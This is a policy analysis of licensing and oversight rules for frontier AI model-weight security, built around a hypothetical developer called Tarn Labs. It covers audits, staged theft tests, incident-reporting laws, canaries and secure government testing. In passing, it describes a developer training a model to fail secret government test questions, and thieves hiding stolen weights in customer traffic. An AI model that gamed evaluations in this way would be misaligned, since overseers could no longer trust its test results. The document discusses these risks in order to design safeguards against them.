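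An agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government limits. The center would have licensed private assessors. The draft would also have had the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the measures that protect model weights. GAO has experience with audits, but it would probably need help from security agencies to judge defenses against foreign spies.

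Private firms could sensibly handle routine audits at SL2 and SL3, while the NSA, which knows secret attack methods, could help design the tests for SL4. But because the NSA also attacks foreign networks, some of Tarn's overseas customers would dislike it having access to Tarn's systems. It might be better for the licensing agency to run the tests itself, with advice from the NSA.

Private auditors have a reason to please the company that pays them. If one firm charges Tarn $2 million and fails it, Tarn may hire a more lenient firm next year. The nuclear industry had an even more obvious conflict of interest from 2004, when its trade association hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for force-on-force exercises. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it could end up testing its own employees.

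People also move between inspecting developers and working for them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote a report on checking developers' claims. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. This isn't improper, and an inspector who has worked at a developer will know where to look. But an inspector who hopes to work for Tarn next year may hesitate to fail it now.

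The agency could reduce these problems by choosing the auditor and charging Tarn for the audit. It could also bar the auditor from selling Tarn other services, and make inspectors wait a year before taking a job there. None of this would help if the only two firms able to do the work already advised Tarn, which is one reason for the government to train its own inspectors.

Thieves can also get in through inspectors. The hackers who stole personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, in a breach disclosed in 2015, used a login belonging to a contractor that ran background checks for the agency. An auditor with access to every frontier developer would be a similarly attractive target. Testers are riskier still, because a successful test leaves them with working instructions for stealing the weights.

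Inspectors at Tarn should follow the same vetting and access rules as its engineers, and the agency should cancel the inspectors' accounts when the inspection ends. Attack tools should stay on machines that Tarn can wipe afterward. An inspector rarely needs to open the weights, since she can check who has access to a file without opening it.

### After a failed test

If testers steal the dummy file from one of the twelve data centers where Tarn runs a model for its customers, Tarn should first block the route they used. CMMC's 180 days would be a reasonable time to finish missing paperwork but far too long to leave a working route to the weights. The nuclear rule is better. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant puts temporary protections in place before the inspectors leave and makes permanent repairs later.

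As a temporary protection, Tarn might delete the weights from the affected data center and send that center's customers to the other eleven. Each would handle about 9 percent more traffic, which might slow the service but would not interrupt it. If the security flaw were in a system that all twelve shared, such as the server that releases decryption keys, Tarn might have to switch off the model everywhere until it had replaced the keys and repaired the server.

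The agency should weigh the security benefit of that shutdown against the harm to customers. A hospital that relies on the model could suffer more from a sudden loss of service than from another day at slightly higher risk. If the vulnerability affects only stored checkpoints, the agency should leave the service running, freeze all copying and take the checkpoints offline.

Tarn would also have to find out whether anyone had used the hole before the testers did. If it had been open for four months and the logs covered only the last 30 days, Tarn could not rule out a theft. The agency should then treat the weights as possibly stolen, even if nobody has found a copy.

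The penalty should depend on how Tarn behaved. If the agency fined Tarn heavily whenever testers succeeded, Tarn would lobby for weaker testers and hide small problems from them. A company that finds a new kind of flaw, reports it and fixes it in three days has done roughly what the license is meant to encourage. If a company had promised a year earlier to fix the flaw and hadn't, it should lose permission to train its next model until different testers have tried to exploit the flaw again and failed.

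## Reporting stolen weights and security breaches

When hired testers find a way to steal Tarn Labs' weights, Tarn has to consider that a thief may have found it first. The government could respond to a theft in ways that Tarn can't, such as seizing a server, warning other developers, or watching for a foreign intelligence service using the model. But the law may not require Tarn to tell the government anything.

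### What developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's amended RAISE Act has the same condition. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, uses the same term but counts unauthorized access even if no one is killed or injured. The EU's AI code of practice treats theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

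Two older rules are useful comparisons. Defense contractors follow the contract clause *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), and companies that hold nuclear material follow 10 CFR 74.11, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on loss and theft.

| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
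| California SB 53, in force | Access to or theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
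| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Any unauthorized access to, change to or theft of weights | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |
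| Defense contract clause, in force | A cyber incident affecting protected defense information or systems, including copying that "may have occurred" | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | No fixed fine; contract remedies and the False Claims Act |
| 10 CFR 74.11, for nuclear licensees | Loss, theft or attempted theft of nuclear material, including a believed attempt | One hour from discovery | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civil penalties and action against the license |

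The state laws require a report from any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a smaller developer could ignore the duty without risking a fine under these provisions.

A first report can be very short. California and New York ask for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers that sign the EU code must also update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days.

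The defense clause is better at preserving evidence. A contractor must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, hand over any malicious software it isolates, and let the department examine its equipment on request. An AI license should include this rule, because otherwise Tarn might wipe a compromised server to restore service and destroy the only record of what had left it. But the clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken "through the use of computer networks", so it might not cover an engineer who walked out with a drive in his pocket.

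The EU code is also less clear than the table suggests about whether its five-day deadline covers theft by people. The better reading is that it does, because the code's glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor". But the deadline applies when the involvement of a developer's model "led to" a breach, which fits a model escaping from its developer's servers better than a person copying a file. The AI Act's preamble, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, similarly ties reporting to serious incidents that a model causes and treats leaks as a matter for cybersecurity.

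### A theft discovered six months later

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and its reporting rules are in force. On 1 March 2027, a criminal gang copies Tarn's best hacking model and starts running it on its own computers. On 1 September, an engineer reading old logs notices that one account read the whole 2-terabyte file at 3 a.m. and sent it to an address nobody recognizes. As far as anyone knows, the theft has not led to any injuries.

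Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires Tarn to report the theft, because it does not count as a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt. Both laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death, but that deadline applies only to critical safety incidents.

In October, the gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Tarn now has a duty to report, but it may never find out that its model was used, because the gang's copy sends nothing back to Tarn and the hospital's investigators may see only ordinary attack tools. If the gang instead stole $900 million from banks and injured nobody, Tarn would probably never have to make a report in either state, because the laws cover property damage only as part of a "catastrophic risk", and only above $1 billion.

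Under the FRONTIER Act, the engineer's discovery probably gives Tarn a reasonable belief that someone stole the weights, so Tarn must tell the Commerce Department by 4 September. It owes no penalty for the six months before the discovery, because the deadline runs from when it learns the facts. If it stays silent for 30 days past the deadline, it could owe $30 million. In the earlier example, software companies could fix 150 serious flaws a month. If they start only when they hear of the theft, the gang has already had a six-month head start, in which the companies could have fixed 900 flaws, and each further month of silence adds another 150.

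However, the bill's trigger may be too broad, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. An engineer who opens a checkpoint folder by mistake has had unauthorized access to weights. Congress could keep the 72-hour deadline for cases where weights may have left the protected cluster, and let Tarn list harmless mistakes in a quarterly report.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, took a sensible middle course. It covered theft, unauthorized access and accidental release of weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a powerful hacking model would probably have met that test on the first day, while a mistaken click would not. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's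 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For stolen weights, the new definition probably matters more than the lower fines, because Tarn can't be fined for failing to report a theft that the law doesn't require it to report.

California's whistleblower protection fills part of the gap. A Tarn employee whose job covers these risks can tell the attorney general about the theft if she has reasonable cause to believe that Tarn's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. According to Morrison Foerster, the RAISE Act has no such protection.

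### What logs and decoys can show

Tarn was lucky to have those logs, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and Tarn has to infer a theft from other traces. A storage log records which account read a file and how much of it. A network log records where data went, and a key server's log records which machine requested decryption of the weights. Together they can show that 2 terabytes went to an unknown address at 3 a.m.

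Logs can't show who was at the keyboard if the thief used a stolen password. They also may not reveal a theft if the thief hides pieces of the weights among answers to customers. If an engineer copies weights from a chip's memory, the storage log may show only the model's normal start-up.

A developer also has to keep its logs long enough for someone to check them. If Tarn deleted its logs after 90 days, the record of the March theft would have been gone by June. The defense clause would not have helped, because its 90 days begin when the contractor files a report. A license should require Tarn to keep logs of access to weights for at least two years. If Tarn produced 10 terabytes of logs a day and paid $20 a month per terabyte for storage, a two-year archive would cost about $1.75 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $200 million that its other controls cost.

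Tarn could also plant decoys, which security teams call canaries. Suppose it stores 10 fake checkpoints among its 40 real ones, with similar names and sizes. No legitimate job needs the fakes, so reading one sets off an alarm. A thief who takes one file at random has a 20 percent chance of hitting a decoy, and one who takes five has a 69 percent chance. An insider who knows which files are real will avoid the decoys.

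Another kind of canary helps identify weights after they have been stolen. Tarn trains its model to answer five odd, secret questions with five odd phrases. If an anonymous website sells access to a model that gives all five phrases, the website is almost certainly running Tarn's weights or a model made from them. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of producing each phrase, the chance of it producing all five would be one in a quadrillion.

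This works only if Tarn can query the suspect model. Tarn could detect a gang that sells access to the public, but not a foreign intelligence service that keeps the model on its own network. Further training can also erase the phrases. Finding no stolen copy is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has one.

Tarn could also plant made-up facts in its training data or research documents. If a rival's model repeats them, the rival probably had access to that material. But the rival might have picked up the facts by distilling Tarn's model, so their appearance would not prove that anyone stole the weights.

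### Suspected and confirmed theft

Suppose Tarn's monitoring flags 200 unusual transfers a year. Within three days, its staff find an innocent explanation for 190 of them, such as a backup that ran at the wrong hour. Ten remain unexplained, and perhaps one of those is a theft.

If the law required Tarn to report only confirmed thefts, Tarn would probably report none of the ten. Confirming a theft might mean finding the copy on the thief's computer, which a private company can't search. Investigators with a warrant could search it, but only if someone told them about the suspected theft.

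If the law required a report of every alarm, five developers like Tarn would send the agency 1,000 reports a year, or about four every working day. Almost all would concern harmless events, and officials might soon stop reading them carefully. If developers had to report only suspicions that survive a quick investigation, the agency would receive 50 a year. It could then compare reports across companies, and the NSA might recognize an address that Tarn did not.

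The FRONTIER Act's wording may not cover these cases. It requires a report when Tarn has a "reasonable belief" that an incident "has occurred". If each of the ten transfers has a one in ten chance of being a theft, Tarn's lawyers could say it does not believe any particular transfer was a theft. The defense clause is better because it covers copying that "may have occurred", and a license should use similar wording.

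The agency should respond differently to a suspected theft than to a confirmed one. If Tarn only suspected a theft, it would preserve the evidence, say in its report how confident it was, and amend the report as it learned more, which the FRONTIER Act and both state laws allow. A confirmed theft would justify warning software companies and planning on the assumption that criminals or a foreign government were using the model.

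Either duty can discourage a company from looking for breaches. Tarn once said that it kept logs but read them only after an incident. A company that does this may never learn the facts that start the reporting period. Such neglect is plausible, since AI companies were slow to notice most of the break-ins that their own tests caused. The license should therefore require Tarn to review its logs continuously, and should start the reporting period when a competent review would have found the problem.

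### Thefts, leaks and unauthorized use so far

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, had found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nothing made public by early December 2026 clearly changes that. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief might leave no trace and the state laws would not require a developer to report a theft that had hurt nobody.

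The best-known losses of model weights were leaks. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. In both cases, someone with authorized access seems to have leaked the weights, so stronger security on the developer's own servers would not have helped.

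None of the three American texts would have required a report of the LLaMA leak, because training the largest version took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold in those texts.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a more recent case of data theft, at a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first of two intrusions, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, criminals took billing information and digital credentials. On 24 October, intruders who had broken into one of its cloud providers reached its development machines, ran their own software there, and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". Greig does not report that anyone took weights, but the description "other AI-related data" is too vague for an outsider to rule it out.

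The case also shows how slowly information about a breach can pass between companies. Notion, a Fireworks customer, says it first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

If Tarn had stored a fine-tuned model with a company like Fireworks, Tarn could not have reported a theft until that company told it. The American AI laws and the FRONTIER Act put the reporting duty on the company that trained the model, not on a separate company that stores it. The defense clause is better because it requires contractors to pass the duty on to subcontractors that handle protected information, and those subcontractors report directly to the Defense Department. An AI license should make data centers report in the same way.

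Criminals can also use a model without having its weights. In attacks called "LLMjacking", they steal a company's credentials, run AI models through its account and leave it with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day and reach $1 million at some organizations, according to Greig. The victim can stop this abuse by canceling the credentials, but that would not stop a thief from using stolen weights. The agency should therefore count unauthorized use separately from theft. A combined total of 501 incidents would not show that 500 were hijacked accounts and one was a stolen frontier model.

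### Should a prompt report protect the developer?

Suppose the agency automatically suspends a developer's license for a month after any theft. Tarn would lose about $500 million in sales by reporting one. If it hid the theft, there might be a 10 percent chance that someone would expose it, and Tarn would then face the same suspension and perhaps $300 million in fines. Hiding the theft would therefore cost $80 million on average, so a manager who cared only about money would keep quiet. Under these assumptions, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 62.5 percent.

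If the agency does not suspend developers simply for being robbed, reporting might cost Tarn only $50 million in lost customers. Tarn would then do better by reporting, even if the penalties for concealment stayed the same.

The Defense Department has adopted a mild version of this protection. Its acquisition policy, also titled *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, says that a reported incident "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" of inadequate security. Officials consult cybersecurity staff and weigh the incident as part of an overall assessment. Reporting does not give the contractor immunity, so the government can still act if the contractor lied about its controls.

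American aviation rules go further. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to a program run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Giving AI developers full immunity would be risky because they could save a lot of money by neglecting security. In the earlier example, weak controls left Tarn $160 million a year better off. Tarn could keep that money and, if its weights were stolen, escape punishment by filing a report within 72 hours. A prompt report should protect Tarn from a penalty for the theft, and perhaps reduce the fine for a security violation that led to it, but should not cancel that fine.

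It is hard to tell how well the defense approach works. Contractors reported 248 incidents before the inspector general's 2019 audit, or about 80 a year. If these all came from the roughly 8,350 companies that the department later expected to need a private assessment, that would be about one report a year for every hundred companies, which seems low for an industry that foreign spies target.

Some contractors probably did not report break-ins they knew about, but others may have noticed none or had none to report, and the count does not show how many fall into each group. The case of the contractor that waited nearly a year to correct its security score is more direct evidence that companies withhold bad news, but it did not involve a break-in.

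Confidentiality also encourages reporting. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident reports to officials who need them, while California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws. If Tarn announced a breach immediately, other thieves could learn of a vulnerability it had not yet fixed, and the original thief could learn that Tarn was watching. But secrecy prevents customers from judging Tarn's security and other developers from learning about a vulnerability they may share.

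California will publish anonymous, combined figures each year from January 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, those figures will either reveal very little or let readers guess which company had the incident. They can also leave out thefts that injured nobody. The agency should warn other developers about the method of attack within days, without naming Tarn. It could then name Tarn and publish the main facts once the security flaw is fixed, or after 90 days, unless investigators need longer.

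The agency still needs the power to suspend a license after a theft, because the thief could come back for Tarn's next model. It should be able to stop training and copying until an inspector confirms that the security problem is fixed. Ending sales of the stolen model is harder to justify, because the thief would still have the file, while software companies would lose a model they need to find flaws before the thief does.

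The longest suspensions should be for concealment. Suppose the agency would bar Tarn from training new models for a year if it caught Tarn hiding a theft, and the ban would waste half of the $4 billion that Tarn spends annually on computers and researchers. Even with a 10 percent chance of exposure, hiding the theft would cost Tarn $200 million on average, four times as much as reporting it. Rewarding employees who expose a hidden theft would make concealment riskier.

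## How secret information would pass between regulator and developer

A warning about a new method of attack can reveal how the government learned of it. If the information came from a spy inside a foreign intelligence service, a carelessly worded warning could get that person killed. Tarn Labs would send the government secrets too, including its security plan, the results of staged attacks and perhaps its model weights. The two directions need different rules because each side owns the secrets it sends.

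### How companies and the government share secrets now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives nuclear plants the secret details of the design basis threat, the attack they must be able to defeat, and the plants give the NRC their security plans. Much of this is shared as Safeguards Information, a legal category for security details that are sensitive but not classified. An engineer can see it if her job requires it and she has passed an FBI criminal-records check and a background check. Nobody may keep it on a computer connected to a network that unauthorized people can use.

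Part 95 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations lets a nuclear company that needs classified information ask the commission for a facility clearance in connection with its license. Under the defense program, Tarn would first need a sponsor with a contract to offer. An AI licensing law should copy Part 95 and let the agency sponsor every developer it licenses.

The Department of Homeland Security runs two other programs. One covers security details that companies volunteer, known as "protected critical infrastructure information". Officials generally can't use these details for other regulatory purposes without the company's consent. Tarn's security plan would not qualify, because the license would compel Tarn to submit it. The other program sponsors clearances for employees of infrastructure companies. These employees usually get a Secret clearance and read classified warnings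 at a government office, so their employers don't have to build secure rooms.

| Program | Who may see the information | Public-records law | Cost of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | People who need it and have passed the checks | Exempt | Civil penalties above $300,000 per violation per day; up to two years in prison for a willful violation, or 20 if meant to help a foreign country |
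| Classified matter under Part 95 | People with a clearance and a need to know, at an approved site | Exempt | Loss of clearance; up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, and more for some nuclear secrets |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Trained officials and contractors who need it | Exempt from federal and state law | Up to a year in prison and loss of the job for a federal employee who knowingly leaks it |
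| Homeland Security clearances | Employees with a clearance and a need to know | Exempt | Same as for other classified information |

Safeguards Information is the best model for Tarn's security plan. If the plan were classified, Tarn's engineers would need clearances to read about systems they maintain, and a Secret clearance takes about five months. Safeguards Information is unclassified but carries serious penalties for disclosure, so a similar category would let the engineers keep working and still deter leaks.

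Congress should also explicitly exempt the plan from public-records laws. The Freedom of Information Act already protects trade secrets, but Tarn might have to defend each page in court.

Even with these rules, an agency that licensed five developers would hold five security plans that could help a thief steal from them. To reduce this risk, it could leave the most sensitive pages at Tarn and have inspectors read them there. If the agency kept a digital fingerprint of the full plan, it could detect any changes Tarn made to those pages after a theft. It could likewise keep only the finding and repair date from each staged attack, and leave the instructions for carrying out the attack at Tarn.

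### A warning from a secret source

Suppose all five developers use the same brand of hardware security key to approve requests to copy their model weights. A source in a foreign intelligence service tells the National Security Agency (NSA) that his unit can clone one of these keys after holding it for ten minutes. A thief with a cloned key could approve his own request. Only twelve people in the unit know about the method.

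The NSA's report names the country, the unit and the date of the conversation. The NSA can write a "tear line" for outsiders, a passage that omits those details so that others can share it at a lower classification. It might say only that someone with brief physical access can copy this brand of key.

That sentence could still expose the source. If every developer replaces its keys a week after the unit perfects its method, the unit's commanders may question the twelve. The agency could instead hire a laboratory to test the keys and base its order on the laboratory's findings. But if this took six weeks, and there were a 2 percent chance each week that the unit would use its method on a developer, the chance of that happening before the order was issued would be about 11 percent.

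The agency could reduce both risks by ordering the fix in stages:

1. On the second day, it briefs a few employees with clearances at each developer. They learn that the key is unsafe, but not who discovered it.
2. On the third day, it orders all five developers to make ten routine-looking security changes. One is that approvers must leave their keys in a guarded room when they go home. Another is that a third person must confirm every copy face to face.
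3. In the sixth week, after the laboratory has found the flaw, the agency orders developers to replace the keys within 14 days.

If the flaw were in software, the patch could go out alongside many others. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

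The NRC issued orders like these in February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, when it required every operating nuclear power plant to strengthen its security. It published the orders but withheld the attached list of measures as Safeguards Information.

If the NSA could lower the warning's classification to Secret, three people at Tarn would need a clearance at that level: the senior official accountable for security, the security officer, and the engineer in charge of the approval system. The engineer must understand the flaw well enough to judge whether the temporary measures work. The staff who move and replace the keys need only be told to do so.

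Telling fewer people about the flaw lowers the chance that one of them is compromised. If three people at each of five developers knew, and each had the 0.1 percent yearly chance of being compromised from the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the 15 was compromised in a given year would be 1.5 percent. If 50 people at each developer knew, it would be 22 percent.

Tarn should nominate these three and two substitutes when it applies for its license, since it can't wait five months for clearances after a warning arrives. In an emergency, the executive order on classified information lets an agency head share secrets with uncleared people to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland.

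Tarn might have good reason to object to an order. The new keys might not work with its approval software, for example. Its engineer can discuss the classified reason with the agency, but its outside lawyers can't unless they have clearances too. The NRC can let the parties to a licensing dispute use Safeguards Information under a protective order if they need it and pass the checks. An AI law could do the same for unclassified secrets and let a judge read the classified report in private.

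Banks and hospitals may use the same keys, and the NSA may want to keep the flaw secret to exploit it abroad. The government already has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would make agencies check whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems. In this example, the agency should tell the manufacturer by the time it orders the replacement, because the attackers will probably hear about the flaw by then anyway.

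Warner's bill would also start a program, lasting at least three years, in which the NSA would share threat information with AI companies. The bill mentions tear lines, classified annexes and company staff with clearances, and it bars the NSA from favoring one competitor over another when choosing participants. But a company must supply AI services to the federal government to take part, so Tarn would be left out if it had only private customers. The program may share intelligence but may not set requirements, so a licensing agency would have to issue the order about the keys. The bill bars participants from disclosing what they learn without permission, but it sets no specific fine for violations. Existing criminal law covers leaks of classified information, but a company that leaked an unclassified tear line might only lose its place in the program.

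*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If the government accepts that responsibility, it should be more reluctant to withhold a warning that only it can give.

### Three bills that would open models to the government

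Three bills would go beyond security plans and give the government access to the models, but none would require Tarn to improve the security of its research cluster.

| Bill | Who gets access | What the developer provides | When | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA | Access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it | At least 21 days before release | No |
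| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | On request, materials that may include weights, code, training data and design details | Before release | Yes, if the developer does not participate or refuses a request |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Access to the model, and information about training, safety tests and release plans | Before first release and after major changes; 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | Generally yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |

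Sen. Warner's office (2026) describes his bill as creating a mandatory secure testing environment. If Tarn released a model without giving the NSA access, it would have seven days to withdraw the model and comply, after which it could owe at least $100,000 a day. Tarn would not have to follow any advice from the tests. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't explain how a developer would take part in a classified review. Tarn could therefore receive a recommendation without being able to see the test behind it.

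The bill would let outside researchers, infrastructure operators and their software suppliers use the NSA's test site. A hospital software company could learn what a new model can do to its product before criminals find out. But more people would then work near the weights. The bill calls the site "secure" but doesn't set a security level or a deadline for deleting the files. It explicitly exempts voluntary incident reports and information shared under its threat-sharing section from public-records laws, but not the weights. Existing exemptions for trade secrets and NSA activities would probably protect the weights, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by exempting them explicitly too.

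The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has a larger gap. It would let the Energy Department ask for nearly everything a thief would want, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing, but it doesn't say how the department must store or protect the material. The department might do this well, given its long experience with nuclear secrets. Developers such as Tarn would also worry about handing over their most valuable asset, because the bill tells the department to propose options for overseeing superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization".

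Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline for its review. This would protect Tarn from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed NSA missed the deadline. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have "full access". That phrase could mean a copy of the weights or a supervised terminal in Tarn's building, and the choice would greatly affect security.

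### Testing at Tarn or making a second copy

The NSA is probably better than Tarn at keeping out foreign spies, but it has lost secrets too. Besides Snowden's documents, it lost a set of hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in 2016. The next year, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disrupt computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

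A government store is especially attractive to thieves if it holds several companies' models. Suppose each of five developers has a 3 percent chance a year of having its best model stolen, and a government store with copies of all five has a 1 percent chance of a break-in. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance that thieves steal all five models from them in one year is about one in 41 million. With the government store, the chance of losing all five is at least one in 100.

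Deleting the copies promptly would help. If each developer submitted two models a year and the NSA deleted each one after 30 days, the store would hold fewer than one model on average. The government would also need to decide who else may receive a copy. Conner lists several open questions about the unpublished federal review framework, including whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

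Testing at Tarn would avoid the second copy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that frontier developers give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to New Jersey 101.5, Anthropic plans to give them desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment. The evaluators would monitor safety practices from inside the company, much as the resident examiners in the 2026 plan would.

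Government tests are harder to run this way if the questions are secret, as they would be with the classified benchmark. If an NSA tester typed the questions into Tarn's computers, they would stay in Tarn's logs, and Tarn could train its next model to fail them. The NSA doesn't want to leave its questions with Tarn, but testing the model elsewhere would mean moving the weights out of Tarn's building, which Tarn doesn't want.

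The NSA and Tarn could meet in a sealed room at Tarn's data center. Tarn would load the weights onto machines there that keep them encrypted in memory. The NSA would control the room and its logs, and bring its questions on a separate drive. Before testing, the hardware would produce a fingerprint of the weights, so that Tarn could not show the NSA a weaker model than the one it planned to release. At the end, both sides would watch the machines being wiped, and the NSA would take away only its questions and the results.

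Tarn's 2-terabyte file would fit on 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The NSA would need more chips to run many tests at once, but not a second data center. Approval for a secure room could take 12 to 18 months, so Tarn would have to apply well before its next release. A small developer could use a room in a shared data center.

The arrangement under the voluntary federal review is less clear. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says that models under review will be kept in "secure environments" and that company employees will face limits on using them for 30 days. "Secure environments" could mean either a government site or a company's own data center.

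Some tests might still require the government to hold a copy of the model, for example to see how it works with classified military software. The agency holding that copy should meet at least Tarn's security level, limit access to named people, delete the files by a fixed date, and tell Tarn within 72 hours if it suspects a theft. Otherwise the license would make Tarn spend $200 million a year guarding a model that a thief could steal more easily from the government.

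### The NSA's playbook

Much of what the NSA knows about defense does not have to stay secret. In June 2025, House members introduced a bill directing the agency to write an AI security playbook (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill that November. According to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025), the playbook would cover weight protection, insider threats, network access and counterintelligence. The NSA would report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment and again a year later.

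To write it, the NSA would interview experts, visit facilities and study the security frameworks that companies already use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. ExecutiveGov says both reports must have a public version, while MeriTalk mentions an unclassified version only for the final report.

A public playbook would reach startups, universities and data centers where nobody has a clearance. Outside experts could also find mistakes in it. In the security-key example, developers could have learned from it months earlier not to rely on one brand of key, without putting any spy at risk. But foreign spies would read it too, so it would have to leave out the newest attack methods and any defense that works only because attackers do not know about it. The NSA also could not revise a public guide fast enough to address an attack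 that began last week.

The playbook would be guidance, so a company could ignore it. An AI license could turn the playbook's main recommendations into requirements and put only the details of particular attackers in a classified annex. Tarn could then show most of the requirements to every engineer who has to meet them.

### Who checks the agency

Secrecy can hide the government's mistakes as well as its sources. In 2004, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began withholding most documents about a fuel plant in Tennessee that supplies the Navy. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there. The leak could have started a chain reaction and killed a worker. The commission did not need to hide the accident to protect the plant from thieves, but the public did not learn of it until more than a year later, from the commission's annual report to Congress.

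The commission has since disclosed more about security without describing weaknesses that a plant has yet to fix. It discloses in public letters whether an inspection found problems, and must send Congress classified and unclassified reports each year on its force-on-force exercises. An AI agency could publish how many staged attacks succeeded, how long repairs took and how many waivers it granted. If it reported that testers had stolen a dummy file from two of five developers, readers would learn that the license wasn't working well without a thief learning which two to attack. But readers would have to trust the agency, because they could not tell whether it had chosen weak testers to make its numbers look better.

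Outside reviewers with clearances could check that. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer says outside testing organizations lack the clearances to replace government reviews. However, the government could clear some of their staff. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill asks for classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible". Warner's bill would go further and put outside experts on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, sponsor them for Top Secret clearances and give them access to threat information.

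However, the board would be a weak check on the agency because it would develop tests and best practices, not investigate officials' decisions. The commerce secretary could also decide that a member should not see classified information, and the bill would then require that member's removal. A secretary could use this power against a critic without giving the public a reason. The member should be able to appeal to an independent panel, and the board should tell Congress whenever it loses a member this way.

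Inspectors general have stronger powers. They can demand an agency's records, interview its staff and report to Congress. The 2016 audit of the NSA publicly revealed that the agency had not finished reforms it had reported as complete, but it came three years after Snowden's leak. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs for political reasons. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

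Congress's auditors do not depend on the president in the same way. A licensing law could give them access to the agency's secret files and require a public version of each report.

The law should also stop the agency from using secrecy by default. The statute governing Safeguards Information requires the NRC to apply the minimum restrictions needed and does not let it withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. An AI law should add time limits. Once all five developers have replaced their security keys, the agency could publish the flaw and the order, while keeping the source's identity secret for as long as that person might be in danger.
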